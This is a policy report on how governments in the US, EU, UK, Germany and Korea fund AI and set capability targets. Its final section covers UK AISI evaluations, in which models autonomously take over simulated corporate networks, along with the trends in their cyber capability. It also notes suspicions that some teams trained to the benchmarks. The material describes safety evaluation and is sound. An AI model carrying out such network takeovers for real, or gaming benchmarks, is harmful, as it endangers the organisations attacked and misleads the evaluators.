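Some state governments also pay for AI research, mainly by giving universities access to computing power. New York's Empire AI, the largest well-known example, began in 2024 with more than $400 million. Up to $275 million of that was to come from the state and the rest from universities and private donors. The state later added $90 million to expand it. The money pays for a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo, where researchers from member institutions such as Columbia, Cornell and the state's public universities can run projects that would cost too much on commercial machines.

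Empire AI exists to support research in the public interest, and researchers decide how to use their computing time. One team might train a language model while another looks for signs of disease in medical scans. A state could measure its return by counting users, papers or hours of computing, but none of these would measure how capable the models were.

California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, created a group to design a public computing cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law provided no money for the cluster. Even the planning depended on separate funding from lawmakers, who would have to approve far more to build and run the cluster.

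## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom fund, and what goals do they name?

The European Union wants up to seven very large AI data centres, and the United Kingdom wants 20 times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030. These are the most ambitious numbers in either government's AI plans, and both are input targets. Neither government has said how capable a European or British model should be, though the EU says in an official plan that it expects the next generation of models to move towards AGI.

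### InvestAI and the EU's mention of AGI

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), launched InvestAI in Paris in February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), it was meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train the biggest models. The €200 billion includes private investment as well as public spending. A spokesperson for the industry association DigitalEurope told Science|Business, a news outlet on research policy, that only €50 billion would be public and that none of it was new money. The Commission had said that its first contribution would come from existing programmes, such as the Horizon Europe research budget.

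The term AGI appeared two months later, in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). The Commission expected the next frontier models to match human capabilities and bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks". It added that progress towards AGI would require helping AI companies grow, for instance through investment funds.

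This wording is less ambiguous than the clause in China's Five-Year Plan because the Commission used the English term and said roughly what it meant. But it is a forecast about the whole industry. "Matching human capabilities" could serve as the level in a capability target if someone specified a test. The Commission gave no test or date and did not tie any funding to the result. Its stated goal for Europe was to become "a leading AI continent", which is as hard to check as "a world leader in AI".

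The numbers in the same passage measure the size of the hardware and the models. Each gigafactory was to have more than 100,000 advanced processors and train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters".

### Who pays for the gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, opened the competition for gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The table lists the terms for each site, taken from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

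| | Medium sites (four planned) | Large sites (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU payment, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

EuroHPC counts chips in equivalents of the H100, a processor Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a site could meet the minimum with far fewer newer chips. In February 2025 the Commission promised around 100,000 "last-generation" chips per site, presumably meaning the latest, so the requirement has become easier to meet. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that EuroHPC uses as its benchmark, already has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. A medium gigafactory could therefore open only slightly larger than JUPITER.

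The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, for the first-phase payments. A further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to as much as €10 billion. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that officials expect at least €20 billion more from private investors, making up the €30 billion in the headlines. The EU's firm commitment is about 3% of that. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, both pointed out this gap on the day of the launch.

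A consortium of companies and other investors will raise the money for each site, build it and cover its running costs. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU and the participating countries will buy computing time from it over five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so the consortium for a large site would have to spend almost €1.2 billion to receive the full €200 million in the first phase. EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site.

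In the first contract, EuroHPC reserves 40% of the public computing time at large sites, and 50% at medium ones, for ready-made AI services such as access to existing models. It considers these services especially relevant to public administrations and small firms. The rest is for users who want to develop, train or adapt models themselves.

A public laboratory training a frontier model would need a large part of a site to itself, possibly for months. The operator only has to provide that much capacity "on a best-efforts basis", alongside its commercial customers' work. That may be enough for a university experiment, but a laboratory could hardly plan a billion-euro training run without a guarantee.

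### How EuroHPC will choose the sites

A country that wants a gigafactory must first promise to buy computing time from it. Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports, citing Politico, that these states have pledged about €3 billion in total, and that France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia have each promised €100 million for a medium site. The Dutch government declined in March because it had no room in its budget and preferred to expand its AI infrastructure in smaller steps.

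EuroHPC and independent experts then score each bid out of 100. Technical quality and financial feasibility count for 40% each, and potential impact for 20%. The technical score includes land, power supply, chips, software and security. EuroHPC rejects bids with fewer than 60 points and ranks the rest using a formula that combines this score with the scale of the site, the quality of its services and the price of the public computing time. It offers contracts from the top of the list until the money runs out.

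This is a sensible way to find a competent data-centre operator, since an operator can't promise how good its customers' models will be. But it means the EU could fill all seven sites with satisfied customers without getting a frontier model from any of them.

Each site must be in the EU and led by a European-controlled organisation, and data from its core operations must stay under EU law. American cloud companies, which may be needed to make the sites profitable in the early years, can rent capacity and run their own services on it without meeting all of these conditions. Bidders must also plan for a European-controlled software stack by the fourth year of operation, but European chips are encouraged rather than required. The chips will mostly be American for now, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get them, according to El Derecho's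 *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

### What the EU has built so far

No gigafactory exists yet. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen welcomes “massive interest” in setting up artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’* reported that by June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission planned to open the formal competition by the end of 2025 but opened it seven months later than planned.

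Bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the deadline is only weak evidence that interest was low, since consortia negotiating contracts of this size tend to use all the time they have. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their national budgets. At the end of November El Derecho reported that bidders for the large sites would have until 30 December.

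Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for time to arrange their financing. She hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). A site has up to 18 months after its contract is signed to begin operating, so the first sites should open by autumn 2028 if EuroHPC signs in spring 2027, but may not open until mid-2029 if it signs at the end of that year.

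Europe has a large network of smaller machines. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and expert help to researchers and companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Some AI factories are running and others are still under construction, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

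### Apply AI, RAISE and the EU's model contests

The EU's Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, directs about €1 billion from existing programmes towards the use of AI in public services and in sectors such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. It supports an older target for 75% of European companies to use cloud computing, AI or big-data analysis by 2030. A company can count towards that target by using cloud software, even if it uses no AI.

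Apply AI also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together. In early 2026 the Commission followed it with a contest for an open model that has at least 400 billion parameters and works in all the EU's official languages. A smaller contest in 2024 set the minimum at 30 billion parameters. The language requirement concerns what the model can do, but the parameter count is again only a measure of size.

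The prizes in the 2024 contest were also small by the standards of frontier AI. Four winners shared €1 million and eight million processor-hours on European supercomputers. A machine with 25,000 processors would use eight million processor-hours in less than two weeks.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the closest thing the EU has to a joint AI research institute. It began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. The Commission described it in the Action Plan as a way to pool resources for researchers who study AI and for scientists in other fields who apply it. Pooling could help a chemistry group that lacks machine-learning experts, or an AI group that lacks data. The pilot's funding is modest, and it has no capability target.

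More money could come from the next EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund with about €51.5 billion for digital technology. This would cover chips, cloud services and many other areas as well as AI, so it is not yet clear how much would go to frontier models. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree to the budget, which the second phase of the gigafactories depends on.

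The EU's AI Act does attach a number to frontier models, but it is a capability threshold, set in training compute.

### The UK's twentyfold goal and the Sovereign AI unit

The UK's main public computing programme for AI is the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and smaller companies time on government-funded machines. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor, who recommended expanding the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The government later promised an extra £1 billion for computing and set a target of increasing capacity from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 in 2030. An AI exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second, measured at the low precision that AI models can tolerate.

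This goal has a quantity, a level, a date and a budget, but it fails the four-part test because it doesn't describe what the systems can do. Meeting it requires computing capacity to grow by about 82% a year for five years. Each of Isambard-AI's chips contains roughly one H100, so the 2030 total would be equivalent to about 109,000 H100s, slightly more than the minimum for one large EU gigafactory in its second phase.

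The UK's goal is a multiple of its own starting point, so it also doesn't measure the UK's position relative to anyone else. If the leading companies expand their computing fiftyfold over the same period, the UK can meet its goal and end up further behind. The expansion could still be a very good investment for British scientists, most of whom don't plan to train a frontier model.

In the plan, Clifford wanted programme directors who could quickly assign large blocks of computing time to important projects. A director could set a small capability target by making a second block depend on the results of the first.

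Clifford also proposed the Sovereign AI unit, with a mandate to maximise the UK's stake in frontier AI. In June 2025 the government gave the unit up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. A "stake" could mean shares in a successful company, control of a technology that others need, or many skilled jobs, and the UK could get any of these without building a world-leading model. One of the unit's first grants, £8 million for the OpenBind project, pays for experiments on how drugs bind to proteins, which produce data for training specialised models that help design medicines.

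The government also tests other people's frontier models through its AI Security Institute, but it does not fund developers to reach a particular score on those tests.

### ARIA and its performance goals

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the British public body most likely to set a technical goal. Parliament created it, modelling it partly on DARPA. It hires programme directors for a few years, lets each choose an ambitious objective and gives them wide freedom to fund or drop projects.

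ARIA's £42 million Scaling Compute programme aims to cut the cost of the hardware needed to train large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000. Researchers are pursuing this with new kinds of chips and circuits that might replace today's processors. The target is clear, but it measures the cost of an input rather than what the models can do. If the programme succeeded completely, a training run that now costs £100 million would cost £100,000 and produce the same model. Developers would presumably spend the savings on larger models, but ARIA does not have to show that they did.

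ARIA came closer to a capability target with its "AI scientist" projects, announced in early 2026. It gave 12 teams about £500,000 each for nine months to build systems that can propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. It expected them to show by the end that their systems could produce new findings. This requirement names a capability and a deadline, but the required level of performance is loosely defined, because a finding can be new without being interesting, and someone has to judge how much of the work the human researchers did.

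These projects are about the size of a first-phase award in the US Genesis Mission and, like those awards, are far too small to pay for a new frontier model. ARIA's largest commitment to AI, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, funds work on mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe.

### Germany's contest for new frontier laboratories

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIND, is trying to create new AI laboratories. Its Next Frontier AI challenge offers about €125 million to European teams with ideas that could overtake today's large language models. SPRIND does not want a European copy of ChatGPT, since a latecomer with less money would probably not catch up.

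SPRIND runs its challenges in stages. A jury picks the first teams using written proposals and interviews, and SPRIND pays them to work on their ideas for a fixed period. The jury then compares what each team has achieved with what it promised, and judges whether its approach could still lead to a breakthrough. The best teams get a larger sum for the next stage, and the others leave the challenge.

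This design ties funding to results without requiring anyone to guess years in advance which benchmark will matter. It resembles the staged planning of Japan's Fifth Generation project, except that SPRIND's teams compete and most of them lose. The jury can also reward a promising method that does not yet beat existing models, which a fixed score would rule out. But outsiders can't easily check the jury's decisions, and it could pass mediocre teams to the final stage because they were better than the rest.

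SPRIND's €125 million is enough to start a laboratory but not to keep it at the frontier. If SPRIND divided all of it equally among three teams, each would get about €42 million, roughly 1% of the estimated cost of one gigafactory. The winners will have to find private investors or public computing time, and the gigafactories may not be ready when the teams need them.

### Why sovereignty and computing came first

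European officials mostly justify the gigafactories by Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Over 80% of the EU's key digital products and services come from outside it, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) describes independence from non-European governments as one of the plan's two aims. If a hospital or defence ministry runs its AI on American machines, a foreign court could demand its data or a foreign government could cut off its access. A data centre under European control reduces that risk, even if the models on it are not the best available.

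Computing also suits the way governments spend money, because a ministry can order chips, count them and open a data centre, but it can't buy a guaranteed research breakthrough. If frontier AI proves a poor investment, the same machines can be used for other work, such as climate science. There is also a good economic argument for adoption, because most of the gains from a technology go to those who use it, wherever it was invented.

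But a government can meet all of these goals while its researchers fall further behind the developers of the best models. If future systems are much more capable than today's and their owners restrict access to them, Europe would have many well-run data centres but few leading models to run on them. This is the main argument for an explicit frontier goal, and it is stronger for the EU than for a small country because the EU could afford to pursue one.

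Some critics want a single joint laboratory. Von der Leyen called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", but CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is one institution with a shared scientific programme, while the gigafactories will be several businesses that rent out computing time. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a blueprint for an actual "CERN for AI". Bálint Pataki, who co-wrote it, nonetheless welcomed InvestAI in February 2025, telling Science|Business that the announced €200 billion was of the right order to secure Europe a place in global AI development.

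Other critics doubt that Europe should build the gigafactories at all. Antena 3 reports that politicians and experts have questioned the business case, and private investors face higher energy prices and slower permits than they would elsewhere. If there are too few European developers to fill the sites, operators will depend on foreign cloud companies for income. A joint laboratory would be a guaranteed customer, but taxpayers would then pay for the research as well as the machines.

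## How does a target of matching the best models work in practice?

Unlike the European Union and the United Kingdom, South Korea specified how good its publicly funded AI models should be. In June 2025, its science ministry launched a competition to build Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. Despite this parity target, the ministry has decided which teams stay in the competition by ranking them against each other, so a team can win without coming near 95%.

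### Where the 95% comes from

In August 2025, the Seoul newspaper 경향신문 reported the competition's target as 95% or more of the performance of leading models such as OpenAI's GPT. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) repeated the figure a year later. Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, a news aggregator's summary, adds that the comparison is with the most advanced systems released in the past six months.

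Official documents can be much vaguer. The ministry's call for suppliers of training data, 과학기술정보통신부's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026), describes the aim as a "global-level" model. In the summary of the national AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the aim is a "world-class" model. Officials still seem to regard the 95% target as theirs. When critics cited it in October 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, replied that the ministry had had to consider whether to keep its target, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

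The target sets the level of performance teams must reach, roughly by the final selection in early 2027. The reported versions of the target don't specify which tests measure "performance" or what happens to a team that falls just short, at 94%.

### Five teams and a rule about originality

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) puts their combined support at 200 billion won (roughly $150 million), or about $30 million per team on average, including data and the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models.

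The ministry provided about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. These figures are apparently per team, since Ryu later spoke of 1,000 each. A medium-sized EU gigafactory is supposed to open with the equivalent of 25,000 older H100s. Even allowing for the B200's greater speed, Korea was trying to match the best models with very little computing power.

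The original plan was to eliminate one team every six months until two remained, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. At the first evaluation, in January 2026, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert opinions and 25 to user opinions. LG came first, and NC AI was eliminated.

Naver Cloud, an early favourite, was eliminated for a different reason. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that the company had adapted existing foreign models, whereas the ministry required teams to train theirs from scratch. This rule makes it harder to match the best models, because the cheapest way to get close to them is to improve someone else's open model. The ministry wanted a model that was both Korean and nearly the best, but it put the first aim ahead of the second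 when they conflicted.

The ministry had lost two teams instead of one, so it held an extra round to find a fourth team. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to reapply. The place went to Motif Technologies, a startup that had failed to make the first five teams.

### Why the model with the best score lost

The second evaluation, in August 2026, included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private company compiles from nine tests covering work as an agent, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The table combines the ministry's totals with the index scores from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

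| Team | Score on the index | Ministry's total out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Advanced |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 | Eliminated |

The ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). It eliminated Motif, the team closest to the frontier on the one test that allowed a direct comparison with foreign models.

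Motif demanded an explanation, and the ministry published the detailed scores. They appear in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), a column by Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 were for the index and 15 were for tests by a Korean public agency. Motif came first on the index but last on the Korean tests, and it also received the lowest scores from the experts and the users.

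Motif complained, among other things, that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the ministry's scoring. The change seems to come from converting a score out of 100 into a score out of 25, which divides every gap by four. Motif's 47 became 11.9 points, which fits this conversion. Lee Seung-hyun, however, defends the smaller gap as a sensible correction for an imprecise measure.

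Neither side raised a more important consequence of the conversion. If the ministry simply divided scores by four, it measured the teams against the test's maximum score rather than against the best models, and the 95% target played no part in the calculation. A team that exactly matched a leading model's score of 60 would have received 15 of the 25 points.

Motif lost mainly because users gave it 14.1 points out of 25, five below the best team. If they had given it the four-team average of 17.6, its total would have been 69.3, just ahead of LG's. Motif asked whether the users knew whose model they were testing, a fair question when one competitor is a startup and the others include two of the country's most famous companies.

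There are still good reasons to listen to users. The index tests only English, and a model can do well on it while failing at long tasks or inventing facts in Korean. Lee Seung-hyun also warns that if the index alone had decided the result, every team would have worked on nothing else in the next round. He is less happy with the expert scores, because ten people's written opinions decided 35 points, and he would rather measure usability by how often a model completes a set of reproducible tasks. The ministry's method may well have picked the products that are more useful to Koreans, but that is a different goal from matching the best models.

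### A new programme with a less certain target

In August, Ryu said the gap between Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first stage. In October he said it had widened since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Both statements could be true, because a Korean model can gain on the models people can buy while the most capable model moves further ahead. Whether the gap is narrowing can therefore depend on which model represents the frontier.

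A parity target rises as the best models improve, but its budget doesn't rise automatically. The ministry concluded that the competition was too small, so the government proposed a separate frontier AI programme for 2027. It would cost 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion, by The Korea Herald's conversion), more than 20 times the support announced for the original five teams. According to 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*, about 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion would buy training data, and 25 billion would go towards attracting 20 researchers from abroad.

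The government plans to invest this money as equity and wants private investors to contribute a similar amount. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament that the original idea was to give the work to the competition's two winners. He said the ministry dropped it because moving from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*).

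Officials have described the new programme's goal in several ways. The Korea Herald reported that the model would be "on par with global frontier models". Bae promised parliament a model good enough to cope with Mythos. At a press briefing in October, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest US companies and suggested coming close to China's top models instead, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Ryu's version is the easiest to check, because many of China's best models are open and the ministry could run them itself. Bae admitted that Korea had no access to Mythos, according to 이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방*. Without access, the government can't independently confirm that its own model matches Mythos.

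The original competition continues, and the ministry plans to choose two of the three remaining teams in February 2027. For this stage, Bae has spoken of approaching the level of the open models used worldwide (서 and 안, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*). That may be a lower standard than 95% of the frontier, depending on how good the open models are at the time.

### Korea's AGI institute, and the alternatives in Japan and India

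Korea's plans for AGI research are separate and have no capability target. Under the national action plan, the science ministry is to found an institute, provisionally named the "National Superintelligence Institute", by the end of 2026 to work on AGI and other technologies that could change the balance of power in AI. The plan promises the institute top researchers, money and independence, and links it to the goal of making Korea one of the world's three leading countries in AI technology by 2030. Korea could meet that goal by ranking third with a model far behind the first two, and Ryu already describes Korea as one of the top three.

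Japan and India give developers more freedom to choose what they build. Applicants to Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry launched in 2024, propose their own models and goals, and the programme subsidises computing power for those it selects. The IndiaAI Mission also selects proposals. In April 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI to train a model from scratch, with access to 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. Sarvam promised a model that could reason, work by voice and speak Indian languages fluently.

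Neither programme defines its goal as a percentage of the best models' performance. This makes it harder to tell whether the funding has closed the gap with those models, but it lets a team succeed at something the leading companies neglect, such as a language with few speakers online. In Korea, a team that did this would raise its score from users but might be no closer to the official target.

### What is 95% of the frontier?

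Suppose the Korean ministry had set its target using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The frontier is the best score at any time. The table shows what 95% of the frontier would have been when the ministry chose its five teams and 13 months later.

| Date | Frontier | 95% of the frontier | When the frontier was at about that level | Permitted lag |
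|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 142.5 | December 2024 | About eight months |
| September 2026 | 167 | 158.7 | April 2026 | Under five months |

A team that stayed exactly eight months behind the leaders would have met the target on the first date and missed it on the second. The permitted gap grew from 7.5 points to just over 8, but the best models were improving faster by then and gained that many points in less time.

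Small revisions to the data can also change whether a model meets the target. OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's figures, just missing the August 2025 target, but 142.7 in a later edition, which is just enough to meet it.

The larger problem is that this index has no natural zero, so a percentage of a score has no fixed meaning. Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same problem. 95% of 20°C is 19°C, but 20°C is also 68°F, and 95% of that is 64.6°F, or about 18°C. The results differ only because the two scales put zero at different temperatures.

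Epoch could subtract 100 from every score on its index without changing the models' order or the distances between them. The frontier of August 2025 would be 50, and 95% of it would be 47.5, which is 147.5 on the original scale. The permitted gap would fall from 7.5 points to 2.5, or about two months of progress at 15 points a year. A ministry could make its target three times as strict with this change alone, and most readers of the law would not notice.

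### Which tests, and which frontier?

Tests that count correct answers have a natural zero, so 95% of the best model's score has a definite meaning. But that percentage is a poor measure of the gap between models when the best ones approach full marks. If the leader gets 98% of the questions right, the target is about 93%, and a model that just meets it makes more than three times as many mistakes as the leader. That difference matters a great deal to a hospital. If the leader gets only 20% right, the target is 19%, which is a gap of one question on a 100-question test.

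The Korean agency's tests may have been close to this ceiling. Motif came last with 12.7 points out of 15, so at most 2.3 points separated the four teams. A test like this can confirm that models are competent in Korean but can't show much about which is best.

A ministry also has to decide whether the frontier means the best single model or the best result on each test. In a hypothetical case, one leading model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and the other scores 60 and 90. Both average 75, so a target of 95% of the best single model's average is about 71. If the ministry instead uses the best score in each subject, the frontier average is 90 and the target is 85.5, which neither leading model meets.

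LG could report that its latest results met or missed a 95% target, depending on which test and rival model it chose. In November 2026 it opened free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, an improved version of the model that had scored lowest on benchmarks in August. On a test of web search, it scored 78 against 75.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or 103% of that model's score. On a test of software development, it scored 59.21 against 64.03 for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, or 92%. LG ran the tests itself, and the DeepSeek model was a light version rather than the company's best, as 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다*.

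LG also says that its model's combined score on 24 measures rose by more than 70% in eight weeks. On one office automation test, the score rose from 16.9 to 74.6. Over the same period, LG cut the number of supported languages from ten to two and did not publish results on Korean benchmarks. None of this proves that LG trained for the tests, and concentrating on Korean and English is a reasonable choice for a Korean company. But the pattern is also what one would expect from a team that had just lost marks on benchmarks and had another evaluation coming.

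Motif faced similar suspicions. Lee Seung-hyun writes that the company had bought datasets related to the Artificial Analysis index. Motif denied doing any special training to raise its score, and nobody has established wrongdoing. Artificial Analysis says it regularly changes its tests and weightings so that developers can't target them, but the ministry had included the index in a published scoring table.

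This problem has no easy solution, because teams deserve to know the rules in advance, and knowing the rules shows them what to train for. The ministry adjusted its criteria as the technology changed, and explained that it was following a "moving target". Lee Seung-hyun notes that when officials explain an adjustment afterwards, it can look to competitors like an abuse of discretion. It would be better to announce the kinds of task and their weights early, keep the actual questions secret, and have an independent body run the Korean and foreign models under the same conditions.

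### Stating the target in months

A ministry could avoid the problem of the index having no true zero by stating its target as a lag. It would find the date when the world's best model first reached the Korean model's current score, and count the months since then. A target of "no more than eight months behind" means the same thing whether the best model scores 150 or 50 on Epoch's index. It is also much easier to explain to a parliament than a target of 95% of an index score.

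Setting the target as a time lag also has problems. The frontier moves in jumps when companies release models, so a tiny difference in the Korean model's score could change its measured lag by several months. If all progress stopped, the measured lag would keep growing by a month every month, even though the gap in ability stayed the same. The ministry would also need comparable scores for older models, so it would have to rerun them whenever the tests change. And a model might be two months behind in mathematics but a year behind in coding.

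Both kinds of target make budgeting hard, because a ministry has to buy chips long before it knows how good the leading models will be. If it wants a fixed goal, it can require teams to match a particular existing model by a set date. For example, it could ask the finalists to equal the best open model of July 2026 on a secret set of tasks by July 2027. The teams would know exactly which model they had to match and could run it on their own computers. But they might succeed and still be further behind the frontier than when they started.

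## How do governments monitor capability instead of targeting it?

Governments monitor AI capability mainly by testing models that private companies have built. The results are often much more exact than the goals in national AI plans. But no laboratory has to reach a particular score to keep its funding, and officials rarely have to do anything when a model does unexpectedly well.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

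The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to measure what the most advanced models can do and how dangerous they might be. One of its tests is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which a model has to take over without human help. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to succeed, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

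AISI gets access to the models it tests through voluntary agreements with developers, who often provide it before release.

AISI also needs tasks that are hard enough to test advanced AI. It used to adapt public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI, and poorly represented how defenders watch for intruders. AISI therefore began building whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

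The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four subnetworks, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's equivalent centre. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. The designers deliberately left a chain of weaknesses that makes full control possible.

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and recorded how many steps the model completed each time. The table combines these results with those of a joint UK-US test in July.

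| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese model (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because it also counts the progress a model makes before it gets stuck.

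AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. This is a judgement about difficulty, not a measured comparison between people and machines. The human baselines for AISI's chemistry and biology questions are firmer, because people with PhDs or similar experience answered the questions. AISI reports that they scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

AISI drew a fairly narrow conclusion from the April test, that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI left practical guidance to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security. The advice was to do the basics, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping logs.

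### The doubling time that kept shrinking

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of shorter cyber tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The tasks become almost three times longer in a year at the first rate, and almost six times longer at the second.

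Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. At the February trend's pace, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after it released Sonnet 4.5, and a later version of Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Only six tasks are that long, and AISI has few human timings for them. Across the whole set, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The February trend seems fairly solid, since leaving out any single model leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

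AISI can say that the new models beat its trend, but not by how much, because they have reached the limit of its tests. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Keeping the cap also lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but it understates what the new ones can do.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The latest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with better security than The Last Ones and no planted route through the network. It took five months to design, build and secure, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

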